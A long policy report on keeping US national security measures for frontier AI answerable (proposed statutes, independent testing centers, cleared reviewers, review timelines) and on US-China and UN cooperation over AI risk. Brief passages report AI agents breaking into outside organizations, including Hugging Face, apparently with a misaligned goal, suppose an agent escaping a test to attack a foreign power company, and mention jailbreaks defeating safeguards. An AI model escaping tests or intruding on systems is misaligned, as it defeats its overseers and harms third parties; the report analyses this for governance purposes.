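Some rules take time to follow and add little or no security. Reporting the same incident separately to California and New York is an example, and a single federal requirement could replace both reports. Permits for data centers may matter even more, because computing power seems to be the lasting part of the American lead. The 2025 plan proposes exempting many data center projects from detailed environmental review. That could do more for the lead than canceling safety tests would, though people near the sites would be affected by noise, water use and air pollution.

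## How can security measures be kept answerable within a country?

A government can keep a test secret and still let someone outside the testing agency check what it did with the result. The United States already does this, with mixed success, for nuclear reactors, dangerous pathogens, foreign takeovers and surveillance. Several designs from those fields could be used for AI.

### A law written for the purpose

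The June letter to Anthropic relied on an export law. A statute on dangerous models could instead set out what officials may do, what findings they must make first and how long an order lasts. Two House bills from July 2026 show how much such statutes can differ.

The original version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary judgment and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the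 order, and could then go to court.

Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gives a similar power to the secretary of homeland security, but only after a "covered incident", such as unintended behavior that kills at least ten people, or a loss of control. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, but the order has no expiry date. Incidents during structured testing don't count, so a jailbreak found by a tester, like the one behind the June letter, probably wouldn't qualify.

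A careful statute achieves little if officials can use a looser one instead. The FRONTIER Act would therefore be the only law federal officials could use to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still cite another ground, such as a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used", which would cover those cases.

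*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts a revised FRONTIER Act among three serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before any advanced model is released. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December.

### Separating the threshold from the test

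Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director helps set the classified threshold and then decides which models cross it. So the person best placed to notice a mistake in the threshold also helped choose it. The NSA is also judging the models' hacking skills, which it could use for its own spying.

The US Atomic Energy Commission had a comparable conflict from 1954, when it both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote the industry. Separating the two roles would transfer to AI more easily than the licensing process. The new commission took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. An AI model, unlike a reactor that runs for decades, may be out of date within a year.

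Separation can also be incomplete. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress required laboratories to register before they could hold the most dangerous pathogens. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the program, which also covers their own laboratories. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the program was not fully separate from the laboratories it oversees.

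### Research centers as outside assessors

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026), a memo by Mingyan Liu published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes moving the testing out of the NSA. The Pentagon would give the work to federally funded research and development centers, which are privately run institutes that the government pays for, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

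The plan has five steps:

1. The agencies named in the executive order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon assigns a center to test it.
3. The center tests the model on isolated computers and preserves the logs.
4. It reports that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or that the result is undetermined.
5. The NSA director reads the report and decides whether to label the model.

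The longer text in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The centers would need 38 to 58 staff-years of work annually and begin with 15 to 30 evaluations a year, which implies an ongoing cost of $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. The memo offers these figures as a starting point and says the Pentagon and the centers would have to produce a firm estimate.

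Liu considered having CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, test the models but doubted that its small budget would let it test enough of them within 30 days. CAISI is also outside the national security agencies that want to keep control. OpenAI prefers a civilian evaluator, and its plan, summarized in Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would make a stronger CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models. Congress could fund that plan instead, though the classified work would still require staff with security clearances.

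The research centers would be independent of developers but not of the government. They get much of their money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and is fighting Anthropic in court. The NSA director would still make the final decision and help write the benchmark. But the centers, rather than the director, would produce a record of the evidence. If the director labeled a model that a center had found to be below the threshold, an inspector or a judge could ask why.

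The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the largest developers hire a government-licensed verifier, who would have access to unredacted records and report at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. But companies that choose their own verifiers can favor those likely to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that AI safety claims already rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. The bill tries to limit this problem with conflict-of-interest rules and annual GAO reports on the verifiers' independence. Funding verifiers through a levy on all large developers and having a regulator assign them would address it more directly.

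### Public criteria, secret details

Nuclear regulation also shows how to publish a security rule without helping attackers. American nuclear plants must be able to defeat a "design basis threat". The published regulation describes this threat in general terms, including well-trained attackers who may have help from an insider or use a vehicle bomb. It doesn't give the number of attackers or their exact weapons. Authorized plant operators see those details, and mock attackers test the plants' defenses.

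An AI threshold could be split in the same way. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the secrecy of the government's scheme but accepts that a public benchmark could show adversaries which exploits the government can't detect.

The hidden part is still open to lobbying. In 2006 the GAO found that the nuclear commission had created the appearance of industry influence by the way it sought the industry's views on a draft description of the threat. Outsiders could not easily judge whether the influence was real, because they couldn't see the details. The FRONTIER Act would partly remedy this for the reports it requires, by making developers describe and justify anything they removed from the public version. If the cuts looked excessive, an official could read the full text privately. That official would also run the whole program,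 so a judge or an inspector might be a better choice.

For pathogens, the government publishes its list of the most dangerous agents and reviews it at least every two years. The FBI also vets anyone who wants access to them, while laboratories' security plans stay confidential. A similar system could work for the "trusted partners" who get early access to AI models. However, dangerous AI skills are harder to list than organisms, and a company can't control a copied file as securely as a laboratory can lock a freezer.

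The memo recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, publish criteria for these partners after public comment. Partners would have to show that:

- they have a specific use for the model in protecting critical infrastructure;
- they can keep it secure;
- the public benefit matches their commercial advantage;
- they will log how they use it.

A business relationship with the developer would neither disqualify a partner nor count in its favor. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost at $2.5 million, plus less than $1 million a year for updates. It cites a cautionary example from 2021, when the government's civilian cybersecurity agency set up an industry partnership without publishing clear criteria for membership. Large cloud and security companies dominated the first group, and the agency's advisers later asked it to explain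 how others could join. Published criteria would help a small water company see whether it qualifies, though a big bank would still find it easier to prove that it can guard a model.

### Deadlines and the right to answer

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. It has 45 days for a first review and 45 for an investigation, with 15 more in extraordinary cases. The president then has 15 days to decide. Intelligence agencies assess the threat, but they don't make the decision alone. The committee can also approve a purchase on conditions, which is often better than simply approving or blocking it.

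In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, although judges could not review the president's security judgment. The same right would work well in AI cases. After the June letter, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

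The deadlines are flexible in practice, because companies often withdraw and refile their applications when the committee needs more time, which restarts the review period. Politics can also affect the outcome despite the fixed process. President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025. Five months later, President Trump allowed the purchase on terms that included a special share giving the government a say in the company's decisions. Two presidents applying the same statute could likewise reach very different decisions about an AI developer.

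### Expiry dates and cleared reviewers

An expiry date makes officials defend a measure again, unless renewal is a formality. For example, presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A measure with no expiry date can also outlast its purpose. In October 2014 the government paused funding for some research that could make viruses more dangerous. The pause was to last until the government had written a new policy, which took three years. The FRONTIER Act's requirement for a fresh finding is better than automatic renewal, but an official could copy the old finding and change the date. A requirement to test the model again would be harder to meet with paperwork alone.

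People who review security measures need access to the secret information behind them. In the United States, a special court of federal judges has ruled in private on requests for foreign intelligence surveillance since 1978, usually after hearing only the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the court had approved. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government in important cases. Britain uses "special advocates" in some security cases, but they generally can't discuss the case with their client once they have seen the secret evidence.

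Security measures should be easier to review in AI than in surveillance, because the target knows about them. A developer can send engineers with security clearances to explain why a test was misleading. The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation did not last long after Anthropic's witnesses answered it.

Legislators with clearance may still be unable to evaluate what they are shown. In 2003, after being briefed on a secret surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A senator reading a classified report on a model's hacking skills without staff would be in the same position. Auditors could help, since the GAO has cleared staff with technical training. Hickok points out that the June order gives the GAO no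 role and doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive every emergency order and a twice-yearly report on how the power is used.

### A route back to ordinary rules

Until 1996 the United States controlled strong encryption as a weapon, and companies usually needed a State Department license to sell it abroad. In November of that year President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods.

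Encryption exports remained restricted for a time after the change of department. The Justice Department gained a say in licenses, and for two years companies could export somewhat stronger products only if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. Clinton's order also declared that officials could not discuss the foreign availability of encryption in public or in court without revealing secrets. The major change came in January 2000, when Commerce allowed exports of most retail encryption after a single technical review. By then foreign competitors were selling similar products, American companies had lobbied for years, and an appeals panel had found the limits on publishing encryption code unconstitutional.

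Transferring authority to a civilian agency helps, but the transfer needs a date or condition that forces the rules to change. An AI statute could provide that any restriction imposed by secret order lapses after a year unless the regulator has proposed it as a public rule for all developers. It could also require a new review once similar models are widely available, because the restriction then burdens one company while doing little to keep the capability from attackers. The comparison with encryption is limited because encryption mainly protects people, even though officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, whereas a model that can break into networks can do direct damage. Officials might reasonably wait to lift restrictions on such a model until defenders have repaired the worst flaws.

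### A model goes through both tracks

Suppose Congress has passed a law that combines these designs. It requires a review of any model that can take over a hardened network in at least half its attempts. A developer thinks its new model may be close to that level and notifies the regulator 30 days before the planned release.

| Day | Public track | Classified track |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The regulator announces the review and its deadline | A cleared research center gets access to the model |
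| 1–15 | The regulator checks the developer's protection of the weights and its plans for incidents | The center runs its secret tests |
| 16–20 | The developer gets an unclassified summary | The developer's cleared engineers see the full results |
| 21–29 | The developer replies and proposes safeguards | The center tests the safeguards |
| 30 | The regulator publishes its decision and reasons | Auditors get the full record, as does a judge if the developer appeals |

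In the first tests, the model takes over the network in 11 of 20 attempts. That is above half, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The center records the result as undetermined and runs 80 more attempts. These would cost about $13,000 at $168 each, the median cost in the British institute's December test. The model succeeds in 68 of 100 total attempts, which is clearly above the threshold.

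The developer then proposes to give the strongest hacking functions only to verified defenders. If the safeguard holds up in the center's tests, the regulator approves the release on the condition that those functions stay restricted. If the center gets past it with a simple jailbreak, the regulator blocks the release for 45 days and states what the developer has to fix. The developer can appeal to a judge with clearance. When the 45 days end, the regulator must allow the release or show with a new test that the danger remains.

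The law also has to specify what happens if the center hasn't finished by day 30. If the model is released automatically, a developer may gain by being slow to give access. If the model is refused by default, officials can block it by doing nothing. A fair compromise would allow one extension, with published reasons, and then release the model automatically. It would also pause the deadline whenever the developer withholds access.

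If a dangerous model is already public, the regulator would have to restrict it first, then give the developer the evidence within days and hold the hearing soon afterward.

### When is a delay worth its cost?

A delay pays for itself, on average, when

p × L > c × d

Here p is the chance that the review prevents a serious harm, L is the size of that harm, c is the cost of each day's delay and d is the number of days. Suppose a day's delay costs $20 million and the review takes 30 days, so the delay costs $600 million. If the chance of preventing a serious harm is 2%, the harm must exceed $30 billion for the review to be worth the delay. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real model.

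The least reliable number is p, because it is the product of three guesses: the chance that the model would cause a disaster if nobody reviewed it, the chance that a review would find the danger, and the chance that the response would prevent the harm. If those chances are 10%, 50% and 40%, p is 2%. If all three guesses are too high by a factor of two, or all three are too low by that much, p is off by a factor of eight.

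| Chance that the review prevents the harm (p) | Harm needed to justify a 30-day delay |
|---|---|
| 0.25% (each guess halved) | $240 billion |
| 2% | $30 billion |
| 16% (each guess doubled) | $3.75 billion |

Nobody has a long record of AI reviews to use in working out which row is right. The last guess also depends on rivals, because delaying one company's model may prevent very little if another company is about to release an equally capable one without safeguards.

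The cost per day is also uncertain. Some sales are only postponed, but a hospital that could have used the model to repair its systems stays exposed for another month. The formula also treats a small chance of a ruinous loss as equal to a smaller but certain loss, while a government may reasonably accept a higher expected loss to avoid ruin.

The calculation is still useful for designing a review. With a harm of $30 billion and a cost of $20 million a day, each extra day must raise p by about 0.07 percentage points to be worthwhile. The first days of testing probably do that, but a week spent waiting for someone to sign the report does not. Low thresholds are also harder to justify under this formula. The FRONTIER Act counts $1 billion in damage from a single incident as catastrophic. At these costs, a 30-day delay to prevent a loss of that size would be worthwhile only if p were above 60%.

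### Leaks, delay and false reassurance

Security officials can object that each additional person who reads a secret might leak it. Edward Snowden, who disclosed NSA surveillance programs in 2013, worked for a contractor, as the proposed assessors would. This risk is a reason to keep the number of reviewers small and log what they read, but not to do without reviewers. Judges and auditors need to know what the test measured, how often the model succeeded and whether the agency followed its own rules, but they rarely need to see the attack code.

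Oversight also takes time, and an urgent order could come too late if it had to wait for a hearing. Provisional orders largely solve this problem, because the review happens while the restriction is in force. But the few people who understand the tests may still have to prepare for a hearing when they should be examining the next model. This burden will be greatest for an agency that can afford only a handful of experts.

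Critics of secrecy worry that a weak reviewer makes a bad system look respectable. A court that approves nearly every request can give officials a ready answer to complaints without changing what they do. Publishing how often reviewers overrule the agency would help, although a low rate could mean either that reviewers are too trusting or that officials have become more careful.

Even an imperfect reviewer can catch some abuses. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's answers to the public as a condition of its release. An auditor with access to the correspondence could see that such a demand had nothing to do with security, even without understanding hacking.

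## Do national security measures help or hinder international cooperation?

A security measure against a danger that other countries share can make cooperation easier, while one directed at those countries usually makes it harder. Some AI measures serve both purposes. For example, a rule requiring American developers to guard their models keeps those models from China, but also from criminals whom both governments fear.

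### Why threats to humanity rarely unite the great powers

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver set out macrosecuritization, which treats humanity as a whole as the thing to be protected. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain, a single worldwide danger ties together many smaller security claims. Climate change, for example, can justify a sea wall in one country and a grain reserve in another. Buzan and Wæver argued that people's desire to protect states and civilizations lasts longer than their desire to protect humanity. One reason may be that humanity, unlike a state, has no visible rival.

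Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why states often fail to act on threats to humanity. His dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, examines three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. No world government can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Sears found that they may agree when their leaders think mainly about humanity's survival, but that leaders who think mainly about national survival fear their rivals more than the shared danger. Which view prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each view's supporters have at home, and what leaders believe about the threat.

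In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes a 2026 journal article building on Sears, describes President Truman as only half persuaded of the need for international control. Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies and alliances had come to depend on the bomb, and giving it up had become very hard.

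Sears called an attempt a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to authority warned of a danger to humanity and proposed a solution, but states did not do enough to reduce or remove the danger. In the wider set of cases listed in *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), the great powers agreed to act on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter (the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war). They did not agree to put atomic energy under international control, ban nuclear weapons, or act on climate change, biodiversity loss or AI.

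These verdicts are open to dispute, because "enough" is a matter of judgment. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) argues that every attempt so far to treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to humanity has failed. Belfield thinks Sears overlooked a success, the US-Soviet limits on ballistic missile defenses. The verdict on AI was also early. Sears died in March 2023, months before the United States, China and more than twenty other countries acknowledged at a British summit that AI carries serious international risks.

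Rivalry may not be the whole explanation either. Uchaev and Kvartalnov focus instead on how policymakers think about time. *My new article* makes a related point about nuclear deterrence, which may fail eventually but probably not this year, so each generation of leaders can leave the problem to the next. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war might kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. If this explanation is right, even friendly great powers might neglect a danger from AI that seemed unlikely in any given year.

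### Shared threats and opposed threats

Buzan and Wæver call the link between national and global security positive when states agree on what the danger is and what needs protecting, and negative when each state sees the other as the danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply this distinction to AI and add that a measure aimed at a rival can still protect third parties by accident.

Safeguards against biological misuse benefit nearly everyone, because epidemics cross borders. A government worried about terrorism might make AI developers limit what their models reveal about dangerous viruses, and make laboratories check who is ordering genetic material. These measures hinder would-be attackers and inconvenience some honest researchers, but they take nothing from other states. A rival state has reason to copy them, since no government wants private groups to have biological weapons. But it could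 also do nothing and still benefit, or let its own companies win customers by offering models with fewer restrictions.

Suppose screening in any one of three similar countries prevents $150 million of expected harm in each of them. If screening costs $100 million, each country will do it without a treaty. If it costs $200 million, a country that acts alone loses $50 million. If all three act, each pays $200 million and avoids $450 million in harm, for a net gain of $250 million. But a country that doesn't screen while the other two do gains $300 million. So cheap safeguards can spread without an agreement, but expensive ones need an agreement and a way to detect cheating.

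**Stronger protection of model weights** benefits the United States at China's expense, because China loses a chance to copy models that cost billions of dollars to build. Other countries also benefit if the protection keeps the models from criminals. China would probably respond by trying harder to steal the weights, spending more on its own models and protecting those models better. Better protection of Chinese models would also be good for the United States, which doesn't want criminals to get them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore treats information security as a form of nonproliferation, like keeping bomb materials from people who would misuse them. However, tighter security makes a laboratory harder for outsiders to inspect, so a rival may assume the worst about its work.

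In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. The winner of a state-funded race to build it might gain a decisive military advantage. Such a race directly targets the rival, but it also puts everyone else at risk if both sides cut corners on safety. A rival that expects to lose can start its own program or try to sabotage the leader's. In an extreme case, it might attack the leader's data centers before the leader could use the new system.

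*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, which it calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If every state expects rivals to disable a bid for dominance, none should attempt one. Other scholars surveyed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) suggest that states could instead deter attacks on AI infrastructure by credibly threatening to retaliate, which could let rivals coexist. Both kinds of deterrence require states to judge correctly how far their rivals have progressed, which is hard with software. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would probably encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and make them unsure who was ahead. It adds that humanity could lose control of AI altogether, which would harm the winner too.

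### The biological weapons precedent

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national action can be a first step toward international agreement, because a government can give orders to its own agencies more easily than it can negotiate with a hundred other governments. They give the example of biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American program in November 1969, partly because American research might help other countries build such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, opened for signature in April 1972.

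Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, before Nixon renounced them. The Soviet Union at first refused to separate them from chemical weapons, but dropped that objection in 1971. The American decision therefore didn't start the talks, though it probably helped them by showing that a great power was willing to give the weapons up.

The United States also gave up fairly little when it renounced biological weapons. It had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. Few officials think of advanced AI as a weapon they could do without. The precedent is therefore a better guide to measures that barely weaken a government against its rivals, such as biological safeguards, than to giving up the most capable models.

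The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program into the largest in history. Belfield notes that it was the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the convention has no inspections, and that the world learned of the program from defectors. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the program who later defected, wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a program of their own until he toured their old sites in 1991.

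Belfield asks whether this treaty was a success. By Sears's definition, the great powers reached agreement but the danger grew. Still, the United States did not rebuild its arsenal, and the ban gave other countries a reason not to start. The treaty's weakness was that each side had to trust the other. National security concerns helped preserve that weakness, since Moscow had a program to hide. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose companies' trade secrets. AI developers and governments would have the same objection to inspectors in their laboratories.

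Compliance would be harder to verify for AI than for biological weapons in one respect. A factory for growing anthrax has some distinctive equipment, but a data center training a weapon looks much like one training a chatbot. If a state announced that it had stopped some kind of military AI research, its rivals would have to trust it.

### What the United States and China agreed on

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

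Trade and chips dominated relations between the US and China in 2025. In September the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies. Partly in response, China announced sweeping controls in October on rare earth metals, which chipmakers need. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, and both governments suspended those measures for a year, which mostly returned the two countries to where they had been. China's account of the meeting mentioned AI as a promising area for cooperation, but neither side announced an agreement on it.

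Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed trade and AI in the same meeting with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

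*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official U.S. and Chinese texts, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese text kept "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House statement that both leaders had agreed on the term "Super Intelligence".

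In a speech in November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let the two sides compare how they test advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side promised to slow down. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As he described it, the agreement goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but "involved" could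 mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list of a thousand targets.

The incident channel could be the most useful part. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company, much as agents broke into outside organizations that summer. Chinese officials might take it for an American attack, and a quick warning through the channel could stop them from retaliating. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

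A government also can't warn others about an escape it hasn't heard of, so the channel depends partly on ordinary domestic regulation to get the facts from companies first.

Security measures did not stop these talks. The American rule on overseas data centers, which Bessent's department helped write, took effect on November 19, the last day of the Shenzhen summit. Export controls and cooperation on incidents can evidently coexist, at least while the cooperation requires neither side to give up anything it values. It is less clear whether security fears helped bring about the talks. The summer's break-ins and the new models' hacking abilities gave both governments a reason to want a communication channel, but trade negotiations were already bringing the leaders together, and AI may simply have been added to a full agenda.

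### Does fear unite rivals or feed the race?

People who want governments to treat AI as a threat to humanity can point out that fear has led rival powers to cooperate before. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and within a year they had set up a direct hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Appeals to good governance rarely get that much attention from presidents. But while fear of an accident led the two countries to find ways to avoid one, their combined nuclear arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s because each still feared the other.

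Fear of a rival can also persist when the rival is behind. The United States began its atomic bomb project because it feared a German one, and continued after learning that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In the late 1950s, many American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. Once officials have told the public that national survival depends on winning, they will find it hard to slow down for safety, even with a comfortable lead. This is a serious problem for any plan to win the AI race first and be careful afterward.

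Making security policy in humanity's name also carries dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether such a policy would safeguard people or globalize power. A government that considered the danger absolute might, for instance, justify mass surveillance to find anyone building a forbidden model. Sears shared some of this worry. In a message that Belfield quotes, he asked who defines "humanity" and "for what ends", since different communities fear different things.

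The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western researchers, have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but they call for joint research and international governance instead of emergency powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells contrast the Dialogues' statements with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023, which compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Dialogues' longer statements are less memorable but give officials something to negotiate about.

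Writing about nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that great powers have to repair their relations and move toward "common security", in which each accepts that it can't be safe unless the other is. That is a lot to ask of Washington and Beijing before they cooperate on AI, and the 2026 talks suggest that they can start with less. Both governments kept describing AI as a contest but still agreed to warn each other about accidents.

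The evidence so far suggests that national security measures are better for cooperation when governments justify them by a shared danger rather than by the threat from a rival country. If American officials say that a model can help terrorists make a virus, they describe a problem that China also has, but if they say that China must not get the model, Chinese officials will see that as a reason to build one. Governments will sometimes have to single out a rival, because espionage is real and some military advantages matter. They can limit the damage to cooperation by asking whether they would welcome the same measure from the other side. The United States would welcome Chinese screening of DNA orders or tighter security for China's best models, but not a Chinese Manhattan Project for AI.

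## Which existing international bodies could handle AI risks that cross borders?

To handle AI risks that cross borders, governments need shared science, common tests, agreed standards, early warning of incidents, and ways to verify and enforce compliance with the standards. International bodies already work on the science, tests and standards. But no treaty specifically requires a government to warn others about an AI incident, and no international body has the job of inspecting AI developers.

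| Task | Main bodies | Who belongs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | Can't demand company records |
| Common tests | Network of government AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, Britain and the EU, but not China | Voluntary |
| Incident warning | OECD incident monitor; US-China channel | 38 countries; two countries | No general duty to warn |
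| Standards | ISO and IEC; Council of Europe convention | National standards bodies; states that ratify | Voluntary standards; broad security exemptions |
| Verification | None specific to AI | None | Nobody has a right to inspect |
| Enforcement | UN Security Council | 15 states | Five can veto |

### Shared science

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who don't represent their governments. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. It also said that policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

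The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI excludes military AI and does not let the panel prescribe policy. The UN doesn't review or approve the panel's findings, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). This lets it work faster than the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the main summaries line by line. But no government has agreed to the AI panel's findings, so each can ignore the ones it dislikes.

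In September the UN's AI panel published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It concluded that the agents had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed them to. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem. The criticism is somewhat unfair, because the panel said the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity basics. But the panel has no power to demand OpenAI's logs, so it can't independently establish what the company's staff knew.

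The panel's work informs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies, researchers and civil society. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes it as a place to discuss cooperation and share lessons. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, ended with a general call for an inclusive and collaborative governance system. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027.

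Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the meeting's concern with the technological gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else. This gap also affects safety, because countries that can't test a model have to trust someone else's results. Xinhua reported that Song Haitao, a panel member, told the meeting that developing countries generally lack the capacity to assess models, audit their security and set standards.

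### Common tests and classified results

The international network of government AI institutes has the testing staff that the UN panel lacks. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

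In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined an open model from Meta and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Suppose a model can break into a certain system in 10% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure, while one who lets it try ten times has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success. Governments need to settle details like the number of attempts before they can agree that a model is dangerous.

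The network can't require a developer to provide a model or a government to act on a result. Its members have run further joint tests, including some on AI agents, but they also publish separately. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, published its December 2026 results on OpenAI's models in its own name.

The secrecy of American testing makes it harder, but not impossible, to share results with other countries. US officials can give classified information to foreign governments, and the NSA has long exchanged intelligence with its counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But the recipient normally can't pass the information on without permission. Britain might learn that a model had crossed the NSA's threshold but be unable to tell Kenya or Singapore.

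Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished August framework lets American developers give foreign governments the models themselves. The framework evidently doesn't prevent all such access, since Britain's institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off after the framework was in place. But this access is fragile, because the June export-control letter to Anthropic, read literally, shut out British government testers too.

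### Warning other countries

At a UN Security Council meeting on September 23, 2026, the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts to share information about new threats.

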